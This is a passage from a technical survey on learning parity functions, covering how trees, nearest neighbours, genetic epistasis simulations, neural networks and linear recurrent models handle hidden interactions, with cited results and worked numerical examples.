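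For the parity of all ten bits, the same training set gives an accuracy of about 11%. Reversing every answer would give 89%, so the predictions contain information about the parity even though they score far below chance. The 68% in the running example depends on having few irrelevant bits. With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits each, only three of them relevant, the closest neighbour typically differs from the test string in about 34 places, and accuracy falls to about 52%.

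### Gains that disappear on new strings

| Learner | Can represent x₁x₂x₃ | Accuracy on the 200 training strings | Accuracy on the 824 unseen strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, naive Bayes, additive model, boosted stumps | no | 59% | 48% |
| Linear model with all pairwise products | no | 71% | 46% |
| Greedy tree of depth 3 | yes | 65% | 50–53% |
| Greedy tree grown until its leaves are pure | yes | 100% | well above 50% |
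| Best tree of depth 3 | yes | 100% | 100% |
| One nearest neighbour | yes, given enough strings | 100% | 68% |

These figures are approximate averages over randomly chosen training sets. The figures for linear models are for least squares, and those for the other methods in that row should be close.

The 59% and the 71% come from chance imbalances in the sample. Among 200 strings, each bit agrees with the label slightly more or less than half the time, and the best of the ten stumps is typically about 56% accurate on those strings. About 70% of the time, this stump uses an irrelevant bit. A model with more weights can fit more of these imbalances, so the pairwise model scores higher than the linear one although neither has any real signal to fit.

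Some scores fall just below 50% because, for any model without the triple interaction, the products of its output and the parity add up to zero over all 1,024 strings. If the total is positive on the training strings, it must be negative on the rest.

Leave-one-out testing trains on every string but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each string. Removing a string from a complete truth table leaves the opposite parity in the majority, so a model that always predicts the majority class is wrong every time and scores 0%. The same happens to any least-squares model that omits the parity term. Duch (2018), in *Separability is not the best goal for machine learning*, reports that off-the-shelf learners score at the 50% base rate in leave-one-out and cross-validation tests on more than three bits, but some of them should score much lower on complete truth tables.

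A held-out set exposes chance gains only if it contains no training strings. If the test strings were a fresh uniform sample, about a fifth of them would already be in the training set, and pure memorization would score about 60%. The test set must also be large enough. With 824 strings, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, so a single score of 53% is weak evidence that a model does better than chance.

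*REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for synthetic XOR data with 500 rows and 20 features. Without label noise, a linear model gets 56% and gradient-boosted trees get 100%. The linear model's 56% could come from fitting chance patterns, since a linear model with 20 weights would get about 58% on its own training rows even if the labels were coin flips. At a noise level of 45%, the boosted trees score 77.6%, although even the exact XOR rule would match only about 55% of such labels. The scores must include some memorized noise, so they can't be read as accuracy on new data.

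### Published comparisons

Topçuoğlu, Evren and colleagues (2025), in *LAFS*, ran an experiment that closely resembles the running example. They generated 15 normally distributed features and labelled each row by the sign of the product of the first three. They then compared methods for identifying these three relevant features, with 50 repeats at each sample size. A random choice of three features would include an average of 0.6 relevant ones.

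| Training rows | Relevant features found by LightGBM-based selection (of 3) | Relevant features found by LAFS (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.12 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.16 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 | 2.18 |

The selection method repeatedly drops the features that LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees, uses least. LAFS is Topçuoğlu and colleagues' own neural method. With 100 rows, every method was close to chance. With 5,000 rows, a linear method and the methods that score features one at a time were still at chance. The success of the boosted trees is consistent with the theory of greedy splitting because there are only 15 features. Five random splits on different features include at least two of the three relevant ones about a quarter of the time, and boosting grows many trees.

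Nguyen and colleagues tested active learning, where the learner chooses which examples to have labelled next, on three-bit parity with up to 26 irrelevant bits and a pool of 100 examples. At first, every method that used trees to choose examples did worse than random selection. The researchers attribute this to chance patterns in the irrelevant bits, which led these methods to select uninformative examples.

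Random forests have similar trouble with continuous inputs. Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, used the target 10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆, with uniform inputs and added noise. The product accounts for about two thirds of the target's variance, but neither x₁ nor x₂ has any effect on its own. With 500 examples the mean squared errors were:

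| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour | 1.29 |
| Constant prediction | 1.03 |
| Random forest | 0.51 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 0.42 |
| Random split random forest | 0.19 |
| Interaction forest | 0.15 |

The two best methods change how the trees split. Interaction forests can divide the data by two features at once, including in the XOR pattern. Random split random forests make a random split followed by the best split in each half, try this several times, and keep the best result. Even with a million training examples, an ordinary forest had a larger error than either method had with 5,000. Nearest neighbours did worse than a constant prediction because copying one label also copies its noise.

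Some recent learners do much better. McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, tested TabPFN-v2, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables that takes a new training set as input and predicts without further training. The model predicted the parity of ten bits with more than 99% accuracy from 127 labelled strings, about an eighth of the truth table. All ten bits were relevant, so the label depended only on the number of ones. A preference for rules that treat all inputs alike would help here, but not in finding three relevant bits among ten.

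Parity is also a traditional benchmark in genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and recombination. Scores depend on which operations the programs can use. A program that can use XOR needs only n − 1 XOR operations to compute the parity of n bits, while one restricted to AND, OR and NOT has to build each XOR from those.

### Simulated genetic data

Geneticists face the same problem with epistasis, where variants affect a disease only in combination. Most of their simulations use SNPs, positions in the genome where people carry zero, one or two copies of the rarer version. *Detecting gene-gene interactions using a permutation-based random forest method* defines a model as pure if no SNP has an effect on its own, and as strict if no smaller subset of the SNPs predicts the disease. Parity on uniform inputs is both pure and strict.

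For example, suppose two SNPs each have two equally common versions, so that half of all people carry both versions at any one SNP. If people get a disease only when they carry both versions at exactly one of the two SNPs, neither SNP alone is associated with the disease.

Urbanowicz, Kiralis and colleagues (2012), in *GAMETES*, introduced a program that generates random pure and strict models directly, instead of searching for them slowly with genetic algorithms. They call these models the worst case for detection, because the association may show up only when all the model's SNPs are considered together. Among 1,000 SNPs there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so some will look good by chance. *Evaluating the detection ability of a range of epistasis detection methods* compares the GAMETES procedure to a Sudoku. The program fills in the 3 × 3 table of genotypes while keeping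 cases and controls balanced in every row and column.

A dataset labelled "XOR" may not have this balance. *Evaluation of epistasis detection methods for quantitative phenotypes* uses 56 datasets from another generator, EpiGEN. Four of them have XOR interactions, in which the effect occurs when a person carries the rarer version at exactly one of two SNPs. EpiGEN is not designed to remove the effects of single SNPs. If the rarer version has a frequency of 20% at both SNPs, 36% of people carry it at each. The interaction then occurs in 64% of carriers at the first SNP and 36% of non-carriers. A linear model on carrier status explains about 15% of the interaction's variance, so a method that finds such a pair may have detected only two single-SNP effects.

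The difference affects which interactions a method detects. In the simulations of *Turning heterogeneity of statistical epistasis networks to an advantage*, three of six tools ranked only two of the four true pairs in their top 15. One version of another tool reported two pairs from a three-way interaction, both containing the SNP that had its own effect. *Assessing the limitations of relief-based algorithms in detecting higher-order interactions* studies a family of neighbour-based methods on 2,100 simulated datasets and points out that real interactions may come with single or lower-order effects that make them easier to discover. Poor results on GAMETES data therefore don't imply that a method will miss most real interactions.

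### Separating limits on interactions from failures of search

A model may score 50% on unseen strings because it can't represent the interaction or because training didn't find it. One can check whether the model can represent the interaction, for example, by writing the correct tree by hand or searching exhaustively. If even the best setting fails, the model is too limited. Otherwise, either the search failed or there were too few examples, and running the exhaustive search on the same training set distinguishes the two.

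*MotherTree* (Wang and Johansson, 2026) tested trees of depth 5 on parity, using the optimal-tree program DL85 as the reference. On the parity of five bits with no other features, CART did better than trees trained by gradient descent. Greedy splitting is easy in this case because every bit is relevant, so no split can be wasted. The paper then added distractors, which were noisy copies of the label. The parity of five bits needs all five levels, so a tree that splits on even one distractor can't be exact. Most of the learners got much worse as the number of distractors increased. The decline was more gradual when gradient descent started from a tree proposed by a pretrained network. Since the type of tree was the same, the improvement came from the search.

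A useful control for parity is an easier target with the same highest-order interaction. Tan and colleagues show that greedy trees do well, with rare exceptions, when the target's terms form a staircase, each adding at most one new variable. In x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the tree can find x₁ from the first term and, after splitting on it, x₂ from the second. If a learner fits this function but fails on x₁x₂x₃ alone, it can represent a three-way interaction but has difficulty finding one without lower-order effects to guide the search.

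A model can also fail because of its last step. Duch describes a network with two Gaussian hidden units whose linear output scored 50% on noisy XOR data. The hidden units had sorted the points into three clean clusters, and a nearest-neighbour rule applied to their outputs was 100% correct.

A pass shows that the learner can find and use an interaction of that order, with that many irrelevant inputs and that much data. The evidence is stronger if the learner also passes when different bits are relevant, and if a linear model fails on the same test strings. Neither result is much evidence about accuracy on ordinary data. Wang and Johansson measured average AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) on 30 yes/no classification tasks from the TabArena benchmark, with up to 200 training examples each. CART averaged 0.670, and DL85, their reference program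 on parity, averaged 0.604.

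## Training neural networks on parity: proofs and experiments

A neural network with one hidden layer can compute any parity cheaply, so when training fails on parity, a lack of capacity is usually not the reason. Most current networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If m of the relevant bits are on, the expression

ReLU(m) − 2·ReLU(m − 1) + 2·ReLU(m − 2) − …

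is 1 when m is odd and 0 when m is even. XOR takes two units this way, and the parity of k bits takes k. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* gives a version with outputs of ±1 that needs k + 1 units and only modest weights.

Training has to find such weights from a random start. It repeatedly computes the gradient, which consists of the derivatives of the average loss with respect to each weight, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small batch of examples.

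### Backpropagation in the 1980s

Parity was among the first problems tried with backpropagation, the standard way of computing these derivatives layer by layer. In their 1986 chapter on the method, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described a small network that learned XOR in 558 passes through the four strings. Another network, with four hidden units, learned the parity of four bits after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 strings. After training, its hidden units counted the ones, and their output weights alternated in sign, much as in Minsky and Papert's parity network. The training set contained every string, so the experiment did not test whether the network could predict the parity of strings it had not seen.

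In 1988, Gerald Tesauro and Bob Janssens measured how the time needed to train a network on parity grows with the number of bits, n. They trained networks on two to eight bits, searched for the best settings at each size, and found that the time increased roughly as 4ⁿ. At that rate, 30 bits would take about 18 trillion times as long as eight.

### Solving for the hidden subset

The examples themselves contain plenty of information. Write the bits as 0 and 1, and let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each labelled string is then a linear equation in the sᵢ, with sums taken modulo 2. Four examples on four bits might be:

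| String | Label | Equation modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0111 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |
| 1110 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the equations for 0110 and 0111 gives s₄ = 0, because equal terms cancel. Adding those for 0110 and 1110 gives s₁ = 1. The equation for 1101 then gives s₂ = 0, and the one for 0110 gives s₃ = 1. The label is therefore the parity of bits 1 and 3.

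Gaussian elimination can find which of n bits a parity depends on in about n³ operations. Some random examples follow from earlier ones, so it needs n + 1.6 examples on average. For 100 bits, that means about 102 examples and a million operations, which take a computer a fraction of a second. These numbers are the same whether three bits are relevant or all 100.

A single wrong label can make this method return the wrong subset. If the label of 0111 were recorded as 0, the same steps would give {1, 2, 4} instead of {1, 3}. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, a set of 100 examples is free of errors only 0.6% of the time. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can learn parity from noisy labels, and several cryptographic schemes rely on that assumption.

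### Why the gradient hardly depends on the hidden subset

Take a network with output f and the squared error ½(f − χ_S)², where χ_S is the parity of the hidden subset S in the ±1 encoding. The derivative of the average loss with respect to a weight w is

average of f·∂f/∂w − average of χ_S·∂f/∂w

and only the last term depends on S. It is the correlation between the parity and the function ∂f/∂w. As with fixed features, the squares of these correlations over all 2ⁿ subsets add up to the mean square of ∂f/∂w. No matter how the network is built, each derivative therefore has a fixed amount of correlation to divide among all the candidates.

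Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a general bound. If |H| candidate targets are uncorrelated with each other, the variance of the loss gradient across targets, at any fixed weights, is at most G²/|H|, where G² bounds the mean squared length of the gradient of the network's output, ∇f. The bound holds for squared error and for the usual classification losses.

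For 30 bits there are about a billion subsets, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target, the signal, is typically about 1/33,000 of G. A batch of B examples estimates the gradient with a random error of about G/√B. Reducing that error to the size of the signal would take about a billion examples per step, as many as there are 30-bit strings. For 100 bits the signal is smaller than the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic. Since the early steps are almost the same for every target, the weights stay nearly independent of the target, and the bound applies again at the next step.

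Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they picked a random subset of the d input bits and trained a network to compute its parity. The network had 10d ReLU units, several times more than it needed. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they could reasonably train.

They noted that bad local minima, where every small step makes the loss worse although better weights exist elsewhere, did not seem to explain the failure. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives an example using tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in pairs up a binary tree and need only n − 1 small nodes to compute parity. The paper proves that there are no bad local minima of minimum norm when these networks learn parity. Yet from one partly trained state, every downhill path has order at least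 n/2, so the loss is extremely flat where the path begins.

### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns introduced a more general version of the gradient argument in the 1990s. In his statistical query model, a learner submits a function q(x, y) of a string and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over the data to within some tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. As Malach and colleagues recount, Kearns showed that such algorithms are easy to adapt to noisy labels. Gaussian elimination does not fit the model because it depends on exact individual labels.

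Parity is hard in this model because each query can be answered in a way that rules out few of the possible subsets. Since y is ±1, any query can be written as a(x) + y·b(x), and only the average of y·b(x), which is the correlation of b with the parity, depends on the hidden subset. The squares of these correlations over all subsets add up to at most 1, so the correlation can exceed τ in absolute value for at most 1/τ² subsets. For all the others, the average of a(x) is a valid answer, and the learner learns only that the hidden subset is not one of those few. After T such answers, the learner has eliminated at most T/τ² subsets.

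With τ = 0.001, for example, each query eliminates at most a million subsets, so learning an unknown parity on 100 bits would take about 10²⁴ queries. In 1994, Avrim Blum and colleagues extended this kind of argument to other classes of functions through the statistical query dimension, which is roughly the largest number of nearly uncorrelated functions in a class.

Gradient descent is a statistical query algorithm if it averages over enough data, because each derivative is an average with some error. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* writes the resulting limit in terms of a network's resources. Suppose it has r parameters, trains for T steps with gradients accurate to within τ, and

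rT / (τ²δ) ≤ ½·C(n, k)

Then for some k-bit parity, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weights at each of those steps are independent of the target. The proof allows an adversary to choose the errors in the gradient. For 20 relevant bits out of 100, a million parameters, τ = 0.01 and δ = ½, the limit is about 13 billion steps. For ten relevant bits it is only about 430 steps, so the bound alone does not rule out large networks learning sparse parities in relatively few steps.

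### A network that can learn every parity

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that a network of polynomial size can learn parity by gradient descent if the batches are small. These results are therefore misstated when people summarize them as showing that no network of reasonable size can do so. For any learning problem that some efficient algorithm can solve from examples, Abbe and Sandon construct a polynomial-size network that solves it almost as accurately when trained by SGD on one example at a time. The starting weights can be computed in polynomial time and, for parity, do not depend on which subset is hidden.

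The construction makes training carry out another algorithm, which for parity can in effect be Gaussian elimination. An update from a single example depends on that particular string and its label, and a carefully designed network can store this information in some of its weights and use others to compute with it. The construction also works when noise polynomially small in n perturbs the updates.

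Abbe and Sandon proved that a network of polynomial size fails to learn random parities when trained on the full gradient, averaged over all inputs, with a tiny amount of random noise. Even with noise variance as small as 2^(−n/10) and nearly 2^(n/10) training steps, its accuracy exceeds 50% by at most 2^(−n/10) for large n. This holds for any architecture and any starting weights that don't depend on the target. Their more general bound weakens as the batch size falls and becomes useless for batches of one.

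Nobody would train such a network in practice, since Gaussian elimination is far simpler. But because the construction exists, the impossibility proofs have to assume either imprecise averaged gradients or some restriction on the network and its starting weights.

### The parity of all the bits

Networks with ordinary starting weights fail to learn the parity of all n bits, even though statistical query bounds do not cover a single known target like this one. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* proves this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, Gaussian starting weights, and Gaussian noise added at every step. The proof uses the correlation loss, which is the average of minus the label times the output. Unless the number of steps is exponential in k, the number of bits in the parity, training leaves this loss exponentially close to 0, the value for a network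 that always outputs 0.

The proof examines how well a single threshold unit correlates with parity. The correlation can reach about 1/√k if all the unit's weights are equal, but with random Gaussian weights, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). The gradients are therefore tiny, and the weights just follow a random walk driven by the added noise.

The effect already appears with two bits. On ±1 inputs, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is 2 when both bits are +1 and 0 otherwise, so its average product with the parity x₁x₂ is 0.5. With uneven weights, the contributions of even and odd strings mostly cancel. For example, ReLU(x₁ + 0.1x₂) is 1.1 at (+1, +1), 0.9 at (+1, −1) and 0 otherwise, so its average product with x₁x₂ is only 0.05.

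Starting weights of exactly +1 or −1 avoid this cancellation. A unit's weighted sum is then n − 2j, where j is the number of positions in which the string differs from the weights, so each unit computes a function of j. Whether j is odd or even determines the string's parity, up to a sign that depends only on the weights.

*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is enough for a network to learn the parity of all the bits perfectly. With the ReLU capped at 5 and on the order of n² hidden units, the network classifies every string correctly after a single full gradient step on the output weights alone. The hidden weights don't change, so the trained network is a linear model on random features. This is consistent with the bounds for fixed features because the target is a single known parity.

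This success is sensitive to noise in the starting weights. Learning still works if the Gaussian noise added to the ±1 weights has a standard deviation at most of order 1/n, but it fails if the standard deviation is a large enough constant. Abbe and colleagues did not determine what happens between these two levels. They also proved that Gaussian starting weights fail for every parity of at least half the bits, and their experiments with other discrete and continuous noise also suggested that the ±1 start is a special case.

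The theorem in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* shows that training gets stuck on long parities, but with 1,000 hidden units, a million steps and noise of standard deviation 1, it applies only to parities of about 2,200 bits or more. In experiments, training already gets stuck at a few dozen bits.

### Sparse parity and the long flat stretch

Ordinary networks can learn parity when only a few bits are relevant. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on parities of two, three and four bits out of 10, 20 and 30, with fresh random examples at every step. They tested 15 network configurations, including some with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, and varied the loss function, the distribution of the starting weights and the batch size (from 1 to 1,024). For every combination, at least one of four learning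 rates led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs.

This is consistent with the failure that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed at 30 bits, because the number of relevant bits matters much more than the length of the string. A random subset of 30 bits has about 15 members, and there are 155 million subsets of that size, compared with only 27,405 subsets of four.

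In almost all of these runs, the loss barely moved for most of the training and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that SGD was searching at random for the right subset. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but none of a million repeated runs did. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and varied little when only the random examples changed. The weights also showed progress while the loss was flat, as the largest change in any weight kept growing.

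### How a gradient reveals the relevant bits

A single ReLU unit whose starting weights are all 1 shows where this progress comes from. Under the correlation loss, the gradient for weight i is, up to sign, the average of χ_S·xᵢ over strings with more +1s than −1s. This product is the parity of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because xᵢ cancels, and the parity of k + 1 bits if it isn't. When k is even, both of these sizes are odd, and the majority function correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so the relevant weights get a larger gradient. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap.

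For 101 bits, the standard formula for majority gives these sizes:

| Relevant bits | Gradient for a relevant bit | Gradient for an irrelevant bit | Examples at which random error equals the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.00040 | about 300 |
| 4 | 0.00040 | 0.000012 | about 3 million |

The signal must still be small because there are about 4 million possible subsets of four bits. But it is spread evenly over them, so every subset produces some signal. Each additional relevant bit multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly n, so learning sparse parities is feasible but learning parities of half the bits is not.

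Barak and colleagues used this gap to prove that SGD learns sparse parities with a hidden layer whose width depends on k and the target error but not on n. The theorem requires an even number of relevant bits, ±1 starting weights and batches of at least order nᵏ examples. Experiments succeed under much weaker conditions, with Gaussian weights and even with one example per step. In both the theorem and the experiments, the total computation grows as a power of n, with an exponent that increases with k, close to the statistical query limit. In the experiments, the growth gets faster for longer strings, so results on short strings may somewhat understate it.

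### Why the loss stays flat

A simpler model makes the sudden drop easy to calculate. Barak and colleagues split the inputs into k equal groups with one relevant bit in each. The model forms a weighted sum within every group and outputs the product of the sums. Under the correlation loss, the irrelevant weights have zero gradient, and the gradient for each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights. If all weights start at 1, the relevant ones remain equal to each other, and their common value w grows at the rate

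dw/dt = w^(k−1)

For k = 3 the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which grows slowly at first and becomes infinite at t = 1. The table shows the resulting accuracy for 300 bits in three groups of 100, using the normal approximation for the irrelevant bits.

| Time t | Relevant weight w | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 99.9% |

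The weights improve throughout training, but the accuracy changes very little until the relevant bit in each group outweighs the other 99 combined. Barak and colleagues proved that for k of at least 3, the share of training time spent at 49% error or more approaches 100% as the groups get larger. They also proved that SGD learns this model with any batch size, which nobody had proved for standard networks.

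In the same experiments, wide networks whose units raise their weighted sum to the k-th power improved steadily from the start, without the flat stretch. A flat loss curve is still poor evidence that a network is learning nothing.

### Inputs and labels that give hints

Parity becomes much easier if the relevant bits have some individual connection with the label. The inputs of Daniely and Malach, half of which have all k relevant bits equal, provide one. Since k is odd, the parity of equal bits is the same as each bit, so overall each relevant bit agrees with the label 75% of the time and each irrelevant bit 50% of the time. (With an even k, the product of equal bits would always be +1 and the hint would disappear.)

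On these inputs, a network with one hidden layer provably learns the parity, while no fixed feature map of moderate size and weight works for every subset. The network picks out the relevant bits mainly in the first gradient step, which gives some of the hidden units nearly equal weights on those bits and very small weights on the rest. Those units then compute functions of the number of relevant bits that are on, and the output layer can combine these functions into parity. The theorem requires the number of hidden units to grow at least as fast as k⁷, and k to be no larger than about the tenth root of n.

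The hint is strong, since checking how often each bit agrees with the label is enough to find the relevant bits. The result is still useful because it separates finding those bits from building the right function from them. Gradient descent is good at building the function once it has a hint about which bits matter, but on uniform inputs it has difficulty finding them.

Shi, Wei and Liang (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, extend the argument to more kinds of inputs. They identify directions in which the gradients of many randomly initialized units point, and prove that training does nearly as well as the best network whose hidden units use those directions. The required width grows as these gradients shrink, so the guarantee helps little for large parities on uniform inputs.

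Extra labels can have the same effect. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to predict the parity of the slopes in several images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. Networks trained for 20,000 steps on the parity alone learned much more slowly than networks trained for 2,500 steps on both the parity and the slope of each line. With enough images per input, training on the parity alone made no progress.

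### Trading width for data

Recent proofs give fairly precise estimates of how many examples training needs. Abbe and colleagues list the best of them. For XOR of two bits among n, a network of logarithmic width needs about n examples, and for the parity of k bits, a 2024 result by Kou and colleagues gives about n^(k−1), which matches the statistical query limit. Leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on k, the comparison for 100 bits is:

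| Relevant bits | Labels needed to single out the subset | Gaussian elimination | Trained network | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 102 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 18 | 102 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 22 | 102 | 1 million | 4 million |

For large n, a fixed kernel needs about n times as much data as a trained network. With more than two relevant bits, however, the network still uses far more data than the problem requires.

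A wider network can learn parity from fewer examples. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* proves this for hidden units that start connected to only a few inputs. A unit that starts with some of the relevant bits, and few others, has a much stronger gradient signal, and a wide layer is more likely to contain such a unit. For k relevant bits out of n, if each unit starts with s connections and s is below k, the required width is about (n/k)^s and the number of examples about (n/k)^(k−s−1). With five relevant bits out of 100, going from one starting connection to two multiplies the width by 20 and divides the number of examples by 20.

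In the paper's experiments, with 50 runs at each combination of width and dataset size, wider networks also succeeded with smaller datasets. Barak and colleagues had found that extra width soon stopped shortening the training time on three relevant bits out of 40, but their networks received fresh examples at every step. Width seems to help mainly when data are scarce. Beyond parity, in tests on 16 tabular classification tasks, wide networks with sparse starting weights did better than standard ones and sometimes beat tuned random forests.

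A network trained many times on the same small dataset often fits the training labels long before it can correctly predict the labels of new examples, a delay known as grokking. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses sparse parity to test a modified hidden-layer gradient step designed to shorten this delay.

*Sometimes less is more* tests a harder case, in which half of the d input bits are relevant, by training ordinary three-layer networks for 10,000 steps of 256 examples each. Accuracy fell as d increased, as the growing number of candidate subsets would suggest, and rose steadily with larger training sets. The networks were less robust to noisy labels than the transformers they were compared with.

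Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, ask how much of a network's width is needed only to find a solution. They measure a layer's effective width, the number of dimensions needed to approximate the outputs of all its units, so a thousand identical units count as one. Their learner receives gradients with errors of up to τ and cannot change its hidden layer if every reported gradient is zero. If the effective width is too small, all the gradients that depend on the target are smaller than τ, so they can be reported as zero and the hidden layer never changes.

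One theorem on learning a parity of k relevant bits out of n, with nonnegative starting weights, requires the effective width times the number of examples to be about n^(k−1), up to logarithms and constants that depend on k. With three relevant bits out of 100, ten distinct features would need about 1,000 examples, and 100 features would need about 100. The upper bound comes from a specially designed layer in which each unit adds up a different pool of inputs, so it shows what is possible but doesn't describe ordinary training. The accompanying experiments support the predicted dependence on n and also examine how real training departs from the ideal trade-off. Once the relevant subset is known, a width of order k is enough to represent the parity, however long the string.

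## Parity as a test of recurrent models and transformers

A machine with one bit of memory can compute parity by flipping that bit each time it reads a 1. The same rule works at every position and for strings of every length. Since all the input bits matter, a learner doesn't have to find a hidden subset of relevant ones.

Researchers still use parity to test models that read long inputs, because it is the simplest form of state tracking. State tracking means working out the current state of something from a sequence of changes, and following a chess game from a list of moves is a harder example. Parity has only two states, even and odd, but each 1 in the input flips the state, so missing a single 1 makes the final answer wrong. Test strings are easy to generate at any length, so the usual experiment trains a model on short strings and tests it on longer ones. Success on the longer strings,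 called length generalization, is evidence that the model has learned the flipping rule rather than a method that works only at the training lengths.

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal state. Older nonlinear designs such as the LSTM compute parity easily, but they are slow to train on long sequences because each step depends on the result of the previous one. Linear recurrent models and transformers can be trained on all positions in parallel, but the standard versions of both have trouble with parity, for different reasons.

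### A linear update that computes a product

A recurrent model can keep a single number h as its state, start it at 1 and update it by

h_t = (1 − 2x_t)·h_(t−1)

where x_t is the bit at position t, written as 0 or 1. The multiplier is −1 if the bit is 1 and +1 if it is 0, so the state changes sign at every 1. For the string 10110:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
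| Multiplier | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| State | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The final state is −1, which means odd. For any given string, each new state is the old state times a number, so the update is linear in the state. It is far from linear in the inputs, because after n steps the state is

h_n = (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)…(1 − 2xₙ)

which is parity in the ±1 encoding, a single interaction of order n. The Minsky–Papert theorem is no obstacle, since the final state depends on every bit.

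The bits interact only because the multiplier depends on the input. With a fixed multiplier a, the update h_t = a·h_(t−1) + x_t gives xₙ + a·xₙ₋₁ + a²·xₙ₋₂ + …, an ordinary weighted sum of the bits. With a = −1, the state matches parity on a string of ones, alternating between 1 and 0, but on 10101 it takes the values 1, −1, 2, −2 and 3, because the sign flips at every position regardless of the bit.

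These models are fast because their updates are linear in the state. Two successive updates combine into one update of the same form, so a computer can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, and process 1,024 positions in about ten rounds.

### Multipliers between 0 and 1

Mamba, a widely used linear recurrent model, computes its multipliers from the input but restricts them to the range from 0 to 1. This keeps the state from growing without bound and lets old information fade, but it also prevents the sign flip.

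A string of ones shows why nothing else can replace the flip. Every step applies the same update, h → a·h + b. If a is below 1, the state approaches b/(1 − a), and its distance from that value shrinks by the factor a at each step. With a = ½, the distance is less than a billionth of its original size after 30 steps, and further changes are too small to represent in single precision. If a = 1, the state grows by b at each step until the next increase is too small to represent, which happens at about 17 million for steps of 1 in single precision. In both cases the state eventually stops changing, while the correct answer keeps alternating between odd and even.

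Sarrof and colleagues proved in 2024 that models of this kind cannot compute parity at every length if each entry of the state has its own nonnegative multiplier. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extended the proof to models such as DeltaNet, where the multiplier is a matrix that mixes the entries. These models can compute parity at every length only if at least one layer has a matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue, meaning that the matrix scales some direction by a negative or complex factor. Adding layers does not remove this requirement, because once the first layer's output stops changing, the second layer receives a constant input and its output eventually stops changing too.

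The theorem assumes finite precision and strings of unlimited length. For strings up to a fixed length n, a model with a = 1 can count the ones, and its output network can convert the count into parity. As Grazzi and colleagues point out, the count needs about log₂ n bits of storage, and the output network has to learn a function that switches between 0 and 1 each time the count rises by one.

Their remedy is to replace each multiplier s with 2s − 1, which widens the range to −1 to 1 without adding computation. They trained models on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, so a score of 0.022 on parity is an accuracy of 51.1%.

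| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| sLSTM (nonlinear recurrent) | 1.000 | 0.787 |
| Mamba, multipliers from 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, multipliers from −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues from 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, eigenvalues from −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

These results are the best of three runs, so they show what training can achieve but not how reliably. But the change from chance to a perfect score comes from the range of the multipliers alone, so the experiment matches the theorem unusually cleanly.

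### Rotations and Mamba-3

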